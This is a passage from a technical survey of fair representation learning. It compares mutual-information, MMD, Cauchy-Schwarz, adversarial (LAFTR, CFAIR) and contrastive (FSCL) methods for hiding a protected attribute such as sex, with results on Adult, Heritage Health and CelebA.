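H(X | S) is the uncertainty that remains about a record when S is known. It depends only on the data, so it can be ignored during training. Lowering the other two terms lowers an upper bound on the leak, but a producer cannot calculate that bound in bits because H(X | S) is unknown for a table like Adult. A weak decoder also makes the bound loose, because its reconstruction error is large even when Z contains the information needed to reconstruct the record.

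On Adult, Moyer and colleagues predicted income with 84.2% accuracy, matching the accuracy of their rerun of the Variational Fair Autoencoder. Their representation made sex harder to predict, but probes still did clearly better than always guessing "male".

### Replacing the decoder with a matching task

Rebuilding a whole record is a demanding way to show that Z contains information about it. Gupta, Ferber and colleagues (2021), in *Controllable Guarantees for Fair Outcomes via Contrastive Information Estimation*, start from the same equation as Moyer and colleagues but replace the decoder with a contrastive task, in which a network has to match records to their representations:

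1. They take a person's record x and the representation z that the encoder produced for it.
2. They collect the representations of everyone in the batch who has the same value of S, including z, which gives M candidates.
3. A network f scores how well each candidate fits x.
4. Training rewards the networks when z scores higher than the other candidates.

The average of the following quantity is a lower bound on I(Z; X | S):

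log [exp f(z, x, s) / ((1/M) × Σⱼ exp f(zⱼ, x, s))]

All the candidates have the same S, so information about sex does not help to pick out the right one. Because z is among the M candidates, the bound can never exceed log M, which is 3.9 for 50 candidates. If Z holds more information than that about each record, the resulting limit on I(Z; S) will be too high.

Gupta and colleagues also gave S, along with Z, to their classifier for Y during training, so Z only has to contain the information about Y that S does not provide. This reduces the conflict between predicting Y and hiding S. This approach can fail when Z predicts Y only in combination with S, because the consumer will not have S.

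The version they used for their main results no longer has the upper bound that justifies the method. They found that counting I(Z; X | S) twice gave a better balance between fairness and accuracy. In terms of the exact quantities, the penalty then becomes

I(Z; X) − 2 × I(Z; X | S) = I(Z; S) − I(Z; X | S)

This is smaller than the leak whenever Z contains useful information, so a low penalty does not imply a small leak.

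The method still performed well in experiments. Gupta and colleagues scored each method by the range of accuracies and parity gaps it could reach, where 1 is the theoretical maximum. On Adult, their method scored 0.307, Song and colleagues' scored 0.251 and Moyer and colleagues' scored 0.182. On Heritage Health, with nine age groups, the scores were 0.319, 0.202 and 0.191. In separate tests on Adult that counted the term only once, the matching task produced lower parity gaps than a decoder. Giving S to the classifier for Y also reduced the gap sharply and lowered accuracy slightly.

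*Conditional Contrastive Learning* (Tsai, Ma and colleagues, 2021) also compares representations only within a group, but adds no penalty on I(Z; S), the information Z carries about the group. Training therefore no longer rewards Z for distinguishing between groups, but does not remove group information from Z. In a test on recordings of 251 speakers, comparing only recordings of the same speaker reduced the accuracy of identifying speakers from 93.4% to 71.2%, still far above chance.

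*Hierarchical VampPrior Variational Fair Auto-Encoder* (Botros and Tomczak, 2018) penalises I(Z; S | X), which measures how much Z changes when S changes and the rest of the record, X, stays the same. It therefore tests whether the encoder uses S as a direct input. The penalty is zero for every encoder that receives only X, including one that copies the values "husband" and "wife" from Adult's relationship column.

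### From mutual information to the parity gap

Even an exact value of I(Z; S) does not directly state how unfair a classifier could be. Gupta and colleagues proved a link between the two. Their argument has three steps:

1. The parity gap of any classifier that uses only Z cannot exceed the distance between the two groups' distributions of Z.
2. I(Z; S) is a weighted average of two KL divergences, one from each group's distribution to the distribution for everyone.
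3. A KL divergence cannot be small when the distance between its two distributions is large.

Their proof measures distance as the total absolute difference between the two distributions, although the parity gap can never exceed half of that. Using the half, and a simpler inequality in the third step, gives

parity gap ≤ √[I(Z; S) / (2π(1 − π))]

where π is the share of people with S = 1 and I(Z; S) is in nats, the unit that results from natural logarithms (one bit is 0.693 nats). In the opening worked example, where the leak was 0.077 bits and the largest possible gap was 0.30, the formula gives a limit of 0.33. The published version gives about two thirds.

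Because the bound on the parity gap grows with the square root of the leak, only an extremely small leak guarantees a small gap. In the run with a limit of 10 on C₁, Song and colleagues estimated I(Z; S) at 0.08. If that is in nats, it allows a parity gap of up to 43 points, more than twice the difference between men's and women's base rates in Adult. To guarantee a gap of at most five points, the leak would have to be about 0.001 nats. An actual classifier may have a much smaller gap than the bound allows, but a producer who wants a guarantee for every classifier cannot rely on that.

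### The Cauchy-Schwarz regularizer

*Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer*, published in December 2025, proposes another measure of the distance between two distributions p and q:

D = −log [(∫ p × q)² / (∫ p² × ∫ q²)]

Like MMD, D is zero only when the distributions are identical, and researchers can estimate it from the same three average similarities:

D ≈ log(average k between men) + log(average k between women) − 2 × log(average k between a man and a woman)

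Because D uses logarithms, it depends on the ratios between these averages, while MMD depends on their differences. According to the paper, this makes D less sensitive to differences in scale between the groups.

It also proves that D is never larger than the KL divergence when both distributions are normal, and presents this as a tighter bound on unfairness. That conclusion doesn't follow from the inequality alone, because the inequality means that a small KL divergence guarantees a small D, but not the reverse. The case for the method therefore depends on its experiments.

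Those experiments apply D to a classifier's predictions, not to Z. The table shows results for four of the penalties the paper compares, on Adult with sex as the protected attribute, averaged over ten data splits. The last column shows how each penalty changed the difference between men's and women's true positive rates.

| Penalty | Accuracy | Parity gap (points) | Change in true positive rate difference |
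|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 16.5 | – |
| Difference in average prediction | 82.4% | 1.3 | +139% |
| MMD on Z | 81.9% | 2.5 | +108% |
| Mutual information between predictions and S | 81.8% | 0.7 | +48% |
| Cauchy-Schwarz | 83.3% | 2.4 | −73% |

The Cauchy-Schwarz penalty reduced accuracy the least of the four and was the only one to bring the true positive rates closer together. Penalising mutual information gave the smallest parity gap. These results do not satisfy equalized odds, because the unequal base rates leave women with a higher false positive rate.

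The Cauchy-Schwarz penalty and the one in MIFair both act on a network's predictions, so they do not constrain other classifiers that people train on the network's internal representation.

### What each penalty can detect

Three invented encoders show how differently the measures respond to a leak. Each encoder gives every person a single number, and half of the people are men and half are women.

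- Encoder A gives every man 0.5, half of the women 0.1 and the other half 0.9, as in the two-prototype example.
- Encoder B gives every man 0.5 and every woman 0.501.
- Encoder C gives everyone 0.5, except for 1% of women, who get 0.9.

The table uses γ = 10 for both measures that need it.

| Measure | Encoder A | Encoder B | Encoder C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference between group averages | 0 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
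| MMD | 1.10 | 0.00002 | 0.0002 |
| Cauchy-Schwarz | 2.51 | 0.00002 | 0.0001 |
| Mutual information (bits) | 1 | 1 | 0.005 |
| Largest possible parity gap | 1 | 1 | 0.01 |

Comparing averages misses the leak in encoder A. MMD and the Cauchy-Schwarz measure detect it easily, but both make encoder B look safer than encoder C, even though B reveals everybody's sex and C reveals the sex of only one woman in a hundred. These two measures depend on how far apart the representations are, but a classifier can use a tiny difference as easily as a large one. If a consumer multiplied encoder B's numbers by 1,000, its MMD would rise to 2.00. Rescaling inputs is a routine step before training a classifier, so a producer can't assume that small differences will stay hidden.

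Mutual information ranks the three encoders correctly, and rescaling Z does not change it. Its weakness is that researchers can only bound or estimate it for realistic representations.

Adding random noise to Z makes small differences harder to exploit. If encoder B added normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to each number, the largest possible parity gap would fall from 100 points to 0.4. Louizos and colleagues used random draws of Z for their predictions and found that the extra noise helped hide S. This protection depends on the consumer receiving only one draw per person, because averaging many draws would remove the noise.

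## Methods that train against an adversary

The penalties in the previous section compare groups with a fixed formula, so an encoder can retain information about the protected attribute that the formula misses. Adversarial methods replace the formula with an adversary that keeps learning throughout the encoder's training. If the encoder starts storing sex in a different form, the adversary can learn to detect that form too. *Censoring Representations with an Adversary* (Edwards and Storkey, 2015) adapted the idea from research on making a model work on a new kind of data.

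### The joint objective

Edwards and Storkey's system has four neural networks: an encoder, a decoder, a predictor that estimates Y from Z, and the adversary. One loss covers all four:

L = α × C + β × D + γ × E

- C is the squared error of the rebuilt record.
- D is the adversary's log-loss with the sign reversed, so it is high when the adversary predicts S well. Log-loss, also called cross-entropy, is the average of −log p, where p is the probability a model gives to the correct answer.
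- E is the predictor's log-loss on Y.

The encoder, decoder and predictor learn to minimize L, and the adversary learns to maximize it. The weight β sets how much accuracy the producer will give up for fairness. If D were the only term, the encoder could succeed by giving everyone the same Z, so L needs at least one of the other terms.

Training a new adversary to its best after every change to the encoder would take too long. Edwards and Storkey therefore alternate small steps:

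1. Draw a random batch of records with their values of X, Y and S.
2. Compute Z, and run the decoder, predictor and adversary on it.
3. Calculate C, D and E and combine them into L.
4. On one batch, hold the adversary fixed and adjust the other three networks slightly to lower L.
5. On the next batch, hold those three fixed and adjust the adversary slightly to raise L.
6. Repeat until the training time runs out, then keep the encoder.

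Gradient reversal trains the adversary and the encoder in a single step. Beutel, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Data Decisions and Theoretical Implications when Adversarially Learning Fair Representations*, put an extra layer between the two. This layer passes Z to the adversary unchanged, but multiplies the gradient by −λ on its way back to the encoder. The same update then makes the adversary better at predicting S and moves the encoder in the direction that makes S harder to predict. Here λ has the same role as β.

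With a perfect adversary, this procedure would minimise the mutual information I(Z; S). This equals H(S) − H(S | Z), where H(S | Z) is the uncertainty about S that remains when Z is known, and also the lowest log-loss any adversary can reach. Moyer and colleagues note that a real adversary may not reach this minimum. The encoder can therefore raise the adversary's loss either by removing information about S or by storing it in a form that this adversary cannot use.

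### Edwards and Storkey's experiments

Edwards and Storkey compared their method with Zemel and colleagues' prototype method on the Adult and Diabetes datasets. For Adult, the protected attribute is sex. Diabetes contains about 100,000 American hospital records. The task is to predict whether a patient will return to hospital, and the protected attribute is whether the patient is Caucasian.

They ran each method with 100 random settings on each of five splits of the data. They scored each model by its accuracy minus t times its parity gap, and used validation data to choose the best model for each value of t from 0 to 3. The adversarial method had the higher average score at every t on both datasets. The difference was statistically significant for most values of t on Adult, and for t up to about 2 on Diabetes. Increasing β relative to γ reduced the parity gap on Adult, but only up to a point.

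These scores describe only the predictor that Edwards and Storkey trained together with the encoder, not what another consumer could do with Z.

In a separate experiment, Edwards and Storkey removed text from photographs of faces. They reduced 10,168 pictures to 100 × 80 grey pixels and printed surnames at random positions on half of the training images. Here S was whether an image contained text, there was no Y, and the output was a cleaned image instead of a compressed representation. A small network classified each 5 × 5 patch, and an autoencoder redrew the patches that probably contained text, leaving the rest unchanged. The adversary took the whole image as input.

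Edwards and Storkey's system for removing text from face photographs never trained on the same photograph with and without text, yet it produced plausible faces, with flaws visible on close inspection. This shows the flexibility of the adversarial approach, since rebuilding a face as a weighted average of prototypes would work very badly. But cues to sex are spread across the whole face, whereas printed text covers a small part of an image. Edwards and Storkey left removing gender from faces to future work.

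### LAFTR and the choice of fairness measure

Madras and colleagues kept the four networks but changed how the adversary learns. Their method is called LAFTR, for Learned Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations. For demographic parity, the adversary maximises

1 − (average error on men + average error on women)

where the error is the distance between its output and the true value of S. For yes-or-no guesses, this equals 2 × BA − 1, where BA is the adversary's balanced accuracy. With the best possible adversary it is therefore the limit on every downstream classifier's parity gap.

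For equalized odds, the adversary receives Y as well as Z, and maximises

2 − (sum of the average errors on the four combinations of S and Y)

Giving the adversary Y changes what the encoder is trained to hide. Suppose Z contains only the true income label Y, and 31.0% of men and 11.3% of women have high incomes. An adversary without Y can guess "man" for high earners and "woman" for everyone else, which gives an objective of 0.310 − 0.113 = 0.197, so training pushes the encoder to hide income. An adversary that already has Y gains nothing from this Z, because people with the same Y have the same Z. Its objective is zero, and the encoder can keep the income label.

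The worst-case argument for equalized odds applies the earlier proof within each label, so it also depends on the adversary having the label Y as an input. Suppose a classifier g favours men among high earners and women among low earners. An adversary that predicts sex by copying g's output must reverse its predictions for one label only, which requires Y. Its objective then equals g's equalized odds gap.

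This proof uses only g's predictions, S and Y, so an adversary that receives predictions instead of Z can measure the gap of the classifier it trains with. Madras and colleagues give their adversary Z so that it covers other classifiers too.

### Why LAFTR does not use cross-entropy

Edwards and Storkey's log-loss averages over everyone, so a small group has little influence. Madras and colleagues illustrate the problem with a representation that is either 0 or 1 and a protected group that makes up 5% of the population:

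| | S = 0 | S = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Z = 0 | 92% | 3% |
| Z = 1 | 3% | 2% |

The adversary with the lowest log-loss gives S = 1 a probability of 3% when Z is 0 and 40% when Z is 1. Both are below 50%, so it always predicts S = 0, which suggests that Z leaks nothing about S. The group-normalized adversary predicts that S equals Z. It is right for 96.8% of the majority and 40% of the minority, which gives an objective of 0.368. A consumer who approved exactly the people with Z = 1 would produce a parity gap of the same size.

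The example makes log-loss look slightly worse than it is. The adversary's probability still rises from 3% to 40%, so the encoder receives some signal, though a weak one, because Z reveals only 0.046 bits about S. Weighting the two groups equally within the log-loss would also solve the problem. The weighted loss may be easier to train with, since Madras and colleagues acknowledge that their loss can be difficult to optimise.

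Madras et al. trained versions of LAFTR on Adult for demographic parity, equalized odds and equal opportunity. When the gap between groups on one of these measures was small, the version trained for that measure tended to be the most accurate for a given gap. The demographic parity version also beat one trained with ordinary cross-entropy. Results were uneven at larger gaps, which they attribute to unstable training.

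### Transfer to ten medical conditions

Madras and colleagues' most useful experiment tests the representation on tasks the producer did not train for. They used Heritage Health, with age over 70 as the protected attribute. They trained the encoder with the equalized odds adversary, using whether a patient's Charlson index was above zero as Y. They dropped the predictor of Y and relied on the decoder to keep the representation Z informative, because an encoder trained only to predict Y would lose information that other tasks need.

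They then fixed the encoder and trained ordinary classifiers on Z to predict ten other labels, each recording whether a patient had filed an insurance claim for a particular group of conditions. Between 9% and 60% of patients had the positive label, depending on the condition. The averages below follow from their results for the ten tasks:

| Source of the classifier's input | Average equalized odds gap | Tasks with the smallest gap |
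|---|---|---|
| Original records | 0.261 | 0 |
| Network trained without a fairness term | 0.244 | 1 |
| Network trained with a penalty on unfair predictions | 0.232 | 1 |
| Network trained against an adversary that receives only predictions | 0.249 | 1 |
| LAFTR | 0.158 | 7 |

LAFTR was only slightly less accurate than the other transferred representations. Madras and colleagues report that it reduced the gap by an average of about 20%, but their figures for the individual tasks imply about 40%. The comparison supports giving the adversary the representation Z, because making one network's predictions fair did little to make classifiers trained on its internal representation fair.

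LAFTR's gaps still ranged from 0.019 to 0.439. The theorem does not cover these tasks, because the adversary compared people with the same Charlson label and the new classifiers predicted different labels. The representation still contained some information about age. A separate network predicted age from it with 76.1% accuracy, compared with about 74% for a constant guess and 78% to 79% for the other representations.

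### Aligning groups within each label

In *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations*, Zhao, Coston and colleagues (2019) train one adversary on people with label Y = 0 and another on people with Y = 1. If neither adversary can predict the protected attribute S from the representation Z, then Z does not reveal S among people with the same label, as equalized odds requires.

Their method, CFAIR, also changes how the system counts errors. For each prediction, it uses the balanced error, which here means the false positive rate plus the false negative rate. The encoder and the predictor of Y minimise

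balanced error on Y − λ × (balanced error on S among Y = 0 + balanced error on S among Y = 1)

while the two adversaries minimise their own errors. Because error counts do not give a smooth training signal, Zhao and colleagues replace them with a log-loss that gives rare classes more weight.

Aligning the groups within each label limits the parity gap but does not remove it. Under equalized odds, the gap is the difference in base rates times the difference between the true and false positive rates. It therefore cannot exceed the difference in base rates, which is about 20 points on Adult.

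The balanced error on Y serves a different goal, which is to make the classifier equally accurate for both groups. Under equalized odds,

difference in error rates = difference in base rates × |false positive rate − false negative rate|

Suppose a model on Adult mislabels 5% of low earners and 40% of high earners, among both men and women. Men's error rate is then about seven points higher than women's because a larger share of men have high incomes. Ordinary training tends to produce such uneven error rates between labels when one label is rare, and balanced error discourages them.

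On Adult, the difference between the error rates for men and women was almost zero for CFAIR at λ = 1,000 and around 12 points for every other method tested. But the sum of the two error rates rose substantially as the difference shrank, so the error rate for women, which had been the lower of the two, must have increased. On COMPAS, where the labels are more balanced, CFAIR lost less accuracy than the other fair methods.

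Zhao and colleagues also tested a version that used balanced error only for the adversaries. It reduced the equalized odds gap on Adult more than LAFTR did. They credit the separate adversaries and log-loss, but both changed together, so the result does not show which one mattered.

### How much data the adversary needs

The adversary needs S only for the records it trains on, which helps when the attribute is expensive or intrusive to collect. Beutel and colleagues used Adult to test how few records are enough. They trained the income predictor on the full training set and the adversary on 500 to 4,000 people, averaging ten runs for each variant. Without an adversary, the model was 82.3% accurate and had a parity gap of 19.1 points.

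In most cases, 500 people, or 1.5% of the training data, were enough to make the predictions noticeably fairer. A sample with equal numbers of men and women improved fairness much more than a random sample, which is about two-thirds male, and its results varied less between runs. It also reduced accuracy more. LAFTR's example suggests why the mix matters, since an adversary trained mostly on men can achieve a low loss by favouring the answer "man".

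Selecting the adversary's training records by income changed which kind of fairness improved. Training it only on high earners did most to equalise the true positive rates of men and women, while training it only on low earners did most to equalise their true negative rates. Training it on both groups improved every measure. A producer can therefore change the fairness goal by choosing different training records, without changing the networks. This can also happen by accident if S is available mainly for one kind of person.

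The result for 500 people concerns the income model's own predictions. With Beutel and colleagues' batch size and number of steps, the adversary would train on each of those 500 records about 6,400 times, so it could learn quirks of the sample instead of patterns that generally indicate a person's sex.

### Why training fails

*Censoring Representations with an Adversary* (2015) described training as unstable. *Simple and Effective Specialized Representations for Fair Classifiers* (2025) still listed instability, along with the lack of formal guarantees, as a known limit of adversarial methods.

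Adversarial training is difficult partly because the encoder and adversary must stay evenly matched. A weak adversary gives the encoder poor information about where the representation leaks group membership, while a very strong one gives it almost no signal. With log-loss, the signal is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the adversary's probability for the correct group, so it is 500 times weaker at p = 0.999 than at p = 0.5. Edwards and Storkey tried pausing the adversary when its accuracy rose above 90% and pausing the encoder when it fell below 60%, which sometimes helped. Moyer and colleagues suggest giving the adversary extra training. When they tested an earlier adversarial method by Xie and co-authors on Adult, a newly trained adversary predicted sex from the finished representation with 88.8% accuracy, against 67.5% for always guessing "male".

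Evenly matched models can still circle a solution without reaching it. In a simple invented example, the encoder has one adjustable number, w, and the adversary has one, v. The encoder tries to lower w × v and the adversary tries to raise it, so the only stable point is w = v = 0. Starting from w = 1 and v = 0, simultaneous steps of size 0.1 lead to (1, 0.1) and then (0.99, 0.2). The pair circles the stable point and moves about 0.5% further away at each step. If the encoder and adversary take turns updating instead, the pair no longer drifts outward, but it still circles.

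Roy and Boddeti (2019), in *Mitigating Information Leakage in Image Representations*, identify a related fault in the objective itself. An encoder can increase the adversary's loss by making it confidently wrong. If the adversary assigns a 1% probability of being male to every man and 99% to every woman, its loss is very high, but anyone can tell the men from the women by reversing its guesses. The adversary soon learns the reversal, and the encoder may then switch the encoding back.

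An alternative is to train the encoder to make the adversary uncertain. The adversary still minimises its log-loss, but the encoder maximises the entropy of the adversary's output, which is highest when all groups receive the same probability. Making the adversary confidently predict the wrong group therefore no longer helps the encoder. The entropy term does not use the true value of S, so it can include records for which S is missing.

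None of this helps if the adversary is too simple to detect the leak. Encoder A from the previous section gives every man 0.5, half of the women 0.1 and the other half 0.9. With equal numbers of men and women, a logistic regression trained on these values predicts 50% for everyone, because the women's values are symmetric around the men's. The encoder would therefore receive no signal to change, even though a small decision tree could identify everyone's sex. Edwards and Storkey's bound on the parity gap applies only to classifiers of the same type as the adversary. Luo and colleagues aim for a guarantee, but in practice they rely on an adversary that is only approximately optimal.

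Feng, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Fair Representations via an Adversarial Framework*, argue that defeating every possible adversary is too difficult to optimise. They replace the classifier with a critic, which is trained to score representations so that the two groups' average scores differ as much as possible. A limit on how steeply the score can change keeps the critic from magnifying tiny differences. If the critic is flexible enough, the largest difference in average scores measures the Wasserstein distance, which is how far one group's distribution would have to move to match the other's.

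Feng and colleagues, however, use a linear critic, which can measure at most the distance between the two groups' average representations. It would miss encoder A completely, as the prototype method's penalty does. Even the exact Wasserstein distance limits unfairness only for consumers whose classifiers' outputs change gradually with Z.

### An entropy-based method from 2025

Klein and Nabi (2025), in *Learning Private Representations through Entropy-based Adversarial Training*, build on Roy and Boddeti's idea. Their encoder produces two representations, a target part to share and a residual part to discard. One predictor learns Y from the target part and another learns S from the residual part. Two adversaries try to predict S from the target part and Y from the residual part, and the encoder maximises the entropy of their outputs. The encoder can therefore put information about S in the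 residual part instead of the part that consumers receive.

They also introduce focal entropy for attributes with many values. For each record, it separates the k values of S most similar to the correct one from all the others, and spreads the adversary's probability evenly within each set. Similar values therefore count for more. When S was the identity of the person in a CelebA photograph, a probe trained afterwards identified 6.1% of people correctly with ordinary entropy and fewer than 1% with focal entropy, while accuracy on the target labels stayed at 90%. A probe with about twice the capacity did only slightly better, at 0.9% instead of 0.7%. Focal entropy worked best with k around 16.

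The protected attribute throughout is sex, which has only two values in these datasets, so there are no similar and dissimilar values to separate, and focal entropy reduces to ordinary entropy. The fairness results therefore test the split representation and entropy training, but not focal entropy, the paper's main innovation. The table compares these results with the best result on each measure from six other methods, whose figures Klein and Nabi took from an earlier paper.

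| Measure | CelebA (Smiling) | Adult (income) | UTKFace (over 35) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, Klein and Nabi | 98% | 85% | 85% |
| Accuracy, best other | 92% | 85% | 82% |
| Equalized odds gap, Klein and Nabi | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Equalized odds gap, best other | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Parity gap, Klein and Nabi | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| Parity gap, best other | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.10 |

The method matched or exceeded the others on accuracy. It also had the smallest equalized odds gaps, but only by 0.01, which could easily be due to chance when the figures come from different experiments. It did not have the smallest parity gap on any dataset. A parity gap of 0.16 means that some rule can predict sex from Z with a balanced accuracy of at least 0.58, so the representation is not invariant to sex.

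The 98% accuracy on Smiling is surprisingly high. Some duplicate images in CelebA have contradictory Smiling labels, so a model that gave both copies the same answer could be at most 98.1% accurate on the pairs that Wu and colleagues audited. In Klein and Nabi's own identity experiment, accuracy on Smiling was 91.2%.

In a second comparison, their method predicted credit risk on German Credit with 80% accuracy, and a probe predicted the protected attribute with 70% accuracy. They call that attribute gender, which the dataset does not reliably record. On Adult, the figures were 85% for income and 62% for sex. That 62% is below the 67% that always guessing "male" would achieve, so it does not show that sex is hidden. The same table lists 68% for Xie and co-authors' method, but Moyer and colleagues' adversary reached 88.8% on the same method.

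## Methods built for face images

A producer can delete the sex column from a table such as Adult, but a photograph has no such column. Information about a person's sex is spread across the jaw, skin, eyebrows, hair and make-up, and any single pixel contains little of it.

Some targets are also hard to separate from sex, so an encoder that removes information about sex may have to remove information about beards and lipstick too. Wang, Qinami and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Fairness in Visual Recognition*, found that for the average CelebA attribute, 80% of the images that have it show the same gender. They had to leave five attributes, including goatee, sideburns and necktie, out of their evaluation because for each one, the images lacked either men or women with or without the attribute. CelebA's test set has only 22 men with the Heavy Makeup label, according to Park, Lee and colleagues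 (2022), in *Fair Contrastive Learning for Facial Attribute Classification*.

The meaning of a label can depend on the person's sex. In *Fair Attribute Classification through Latent Space De-biasing*, Ramaswamy, Kim and Russakovsky (2020) sorted 26 CelebA attributes by eye into three groups. Six, including Big Nose and Wavy Hair, seemed inconsistently labelled. Another six, including Young and Attractive, seemed to follow different standards for men and women. For example, men labelled Young often look much older than women with the same label. The other 14, including Smiling and Bags Under Eyes, seemed reasonably consistent.

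### Why adversarial removal costs accuracy

Wang and colleagues compared several ways to stop an image classifier from relying on a protected attribute. They first ran an artificial test on 50,000 small pictures of ten kinds of object. They made 95% of the pictures greyscale for five of the kinds and 5% for the other five, so that colour stood in for the protected attribute. They then repeated the comparison on 34 CelebA attributes, with gender as the protected attribute. The CelebA scores are average precision, weighted so that men and women count equally among the images that have the attribute being predicted.

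| Method | Accuracy on objects | Average precision on CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 88.5% | 74.7% |
| Training against an adversary | 83.8% | 71.9% |
| Showing rare combinations more often | 89.1% | 77.6% |
| Separate outputs for each group | 92.0% | 76.3% |

Adversarial training did worse than no intervention on both datasets. Wang and colleagues attribute this to overlap between the features that reveal the protected attribute and those the task needs. To check, they trained a network only on colour pictures, so it had no reason to associate colour with any kind of object. A linear model could still use the network's features to tell colour from greyscale pictures with 82% accuracy. Removing this information therefore damages features that help an encoder recognise objects. On the biased data, adversarial training reduced accuracy on the task, and colour could still be predicted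 with 78.2% accuracy, down from 99.0%.

Which layer the adversary acts on may also matter. In *Deep Concept Removal*, Klochkov, Ton and colleagues (2023) trained networks to read digits on striped backgrounds and used an adversary to remove the stripes from what the networks learned. With the adversary on the last hidden layer, two networks reached up to 98% accuracy on digits without stripes, but a third, whose layers narrow sharply, reached only 84%. Adding an adversary at its widest layer raised this to about 98%. They suggest that narrowing mixes the unwanted concept with useful ones, so removing it later damages them too. The same could be true of faces, but this experiment used only digits.

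The method with separate outputs uses one shared network with two outputs for each target, such as smiling: one for men and one for women. Each training image updates only the output for its own group. For a new image, the model adds the two scores, so it does not need a label for the person's sex. Sex is constant within each group, so it cannot help either output predict who is smiling. The method does not try to hide any information, so the shared network can keep every useful feature.

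But the shared features also retain information about sex, and a consumer who received them could probably recover it. The comparison is therefore good evidence that hiding S is an inefficient way to improve one classifier, but it does not show a producer a more efficient way to make features invariant to S.

The other methods rank less consistently. Showing rare combinations more often worked best on CelebA but did worse than ordinary training when the rare pictures looked very different from the common ones. Separate outputs improved results on 24 of the 34 CelebA attributes, and helped most where one gender made up over 80% of the examples. *Fair Visual Recognition in Limited Data Regime using Self-Supervision and Self-Distillation* (2021) found that methods of this kind lose much of their effect when training data is scarce.

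### Splitting the code into removable parts

One way to handle overlap between sex and useful features is to encode sex in a separate part of the representation and then delete that part. *Flexibly Fair Representation Learning by Disentanglement* (Creager, Madras and colleagues, 2019) does this with a variational autoencoder called FFVAE. It encodes each protected attribute sⱼ as one number, bⱼ, and everything else as a vector u. The producer can hide sex by deleting its number or replacing it with noise, and can hide sex and age together by deleting both numbers. One encoder can therefore serve consumers who need different attributes hidden, and it needs only the photograph to encode a new person.

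Training maximises

E[log p(x | u, b)] + α × E[log p(s | b)] − γ × KL(q(u, b) ‖ q(u) × Πⱼ q(bⱼ)) − KL(q(u, b | x) ‖ p(u, b))

- The first term rewards accurate rebuilding of the photograph.
- The second rewards predicting each protected attribute from its own number.
- The third penalises any statistical dependence between u and the numbers in b, or among those numbers.
- The fourth is the usual penalty on information in a variational autoencoder.

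Deleting bⱼ hides sⱼ completely only if bⱼ contains all the evidence about sⱼ. Suppose half of the people in a dataset have a strong jaw and half, independently, have heavy eyebrows, and annotators label everyone with at least one of these features "Male". If bⱼ records the jaw and u records the eyebrows, the third term is zero. After the producer deletes bⱼ, u still shows heavy eyebrows for two-thirds of the men and none of the women. The second term discourages this by rewarding a more accurate bⱼ, but does not rule it out.

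The terms also conflict when protected attributes are correlated with each other, because two numbers cannot be independent and also fully reveal two correlated attributes. Creager and colleagues chose Chubby, Eyeglasses and Male for their CelebA experiment partly because these are only weakly correlated.

FFVAE's clearest result comes from artificial pictures of white shapes, in which shape was correlated with horizontal position. When shape was the protected attribute and a classifier predicted position, FFVAE almost eliminated the parity gap and lost little accuracy. The other autoencoders tested reduced the gap by at most about 0.05.

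On CelebA, FFVAE had mixed results in predicting Heavy Makeup with three single protected attributes and 12 combinations of two. For men without glasses, it was more accurate than a standard alternative at every size of parity gap. For people who were neither chubby nor wearing glasses, it found no solution with a small gap. Heavy Makeup is a hard test because even a perfect classifier would have a large parity gap by sex.

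Part of the protection came from noise, because Creager and colleagues trained the consumer's classifier on fresh random draws of each person's code. When they used the average code instead, accuracy rose but the parity gap grew much wider. A producer who shared the averages would therefore lose this part of the protection.

Splitting the code can also discard useful information. Park and colleagues note that information relevant to both the target and the protected attribute ends up in the deleted part, and that a later method, FD-VAE, adds a third part to keep it. *README* (2020), which also splits the code, had smaller gaps than FFVAE in all four of its CelebA tests, by 6.3% to 12.6% on equalized odds, with similar accuracy.

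### Choosing pairs so that sex does not help

Park and colleagues work with contrastive learning, which trains an encoder by comparing images. For each image i, called the anchor, the standard version with labels minimises

−average over p of log [exp(zᵢ · zₚ / τ) / Σₐ exp(zᵢ · zₐ / τ)]

Here p runs over the images with the same target label as the anchor, and a runs over all the other images in the batch. The product zᵢ · zₚ measures how similar two representations are, and τ is a constant set to 0.1. The loss falls as the representations of images with the same label become more similar and those of images with different labels become less similar.

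Suppose most of the images labelled Attractive show women and most of the others show men. The encoder can then lower the loss by giving women similar representations that differ from men's, even if it learns nothing else. Park and colleagues prove that, for an idealised biased dataset, the loss falls as the representation Z reveals more about the protected attribute S.

Their Fair Supervised Contrastive Loss (FSCL) changes only the denominator of the supervised contrastive loss, which now sums over just the images that have a different target label from the anchor but the same value of S. If the anchor is a woman labelled Attractive, these are all images of women without that label. If Z stored sex, her representation would be more similar to theirs and less similar to those of men labelled Attractive, which the loss pulls towards hers. Both effects raise the loss. Tsai and colleagues' comparisons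 within a single group do not penalise storing S in this way.

A second version, FSCL+, also gives the four combinations of Y and S equal weight, because the standard loss favours the larger ones. After training, Park and colleagues freeze the encoder and train an ordinary classifier on its output. The table shows their results on CelebA with Male as the protected attribute. They average the differences in true and false positive rates instead of adding them, so their gaps are half the equalized odds gap defined at the start.

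| Method | Accuracy, Attractive | Gap, Attractive (points) | Accuracy, Bags Under Eyes | Gap, Bags Under Eyes (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 79.6% | 27.8 | 83.9% | 15.0 |
| Standard contrastive loss | 80.5% | 30.5 | 84.3% | 20.8 |
| Gradient reversal | 77.2% | 24.9 | 81.9% | 6.7 |
| FD-VAE | 76.9% | 15.1 | 82.6% | 5.7 |
| FSCL | 79.1% | 11.5 | 82.7% | 3.8 |
| FSCL+ | 79.1% | 6.5 | 83.4% | 3.0 |

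The figures for Bags Under Eyes are more informative, because that label seems to mean the same thing for men and women. FSCL+ cut the gap for that label by four-fifths and lost half a point of accuracy. FSCL+ worked less well for age. With Young as the protected attribute and Attractive as the target, the gap was 16.8 points with ordinary training and 12.4 with FSCL+.

Adding an adversary to FSCL+ through gradient reversal widened the gap on Attractive from 6.5 to 9.0 points. The method can also be trained with few true labels. When S. Park and colleagues kept the true labels for 5% of the images and used a classifier's predictions for the rest, the gap was 18.8 points, still below the 21.0 that the standard contrastive loss reached with an adversary and every true label.

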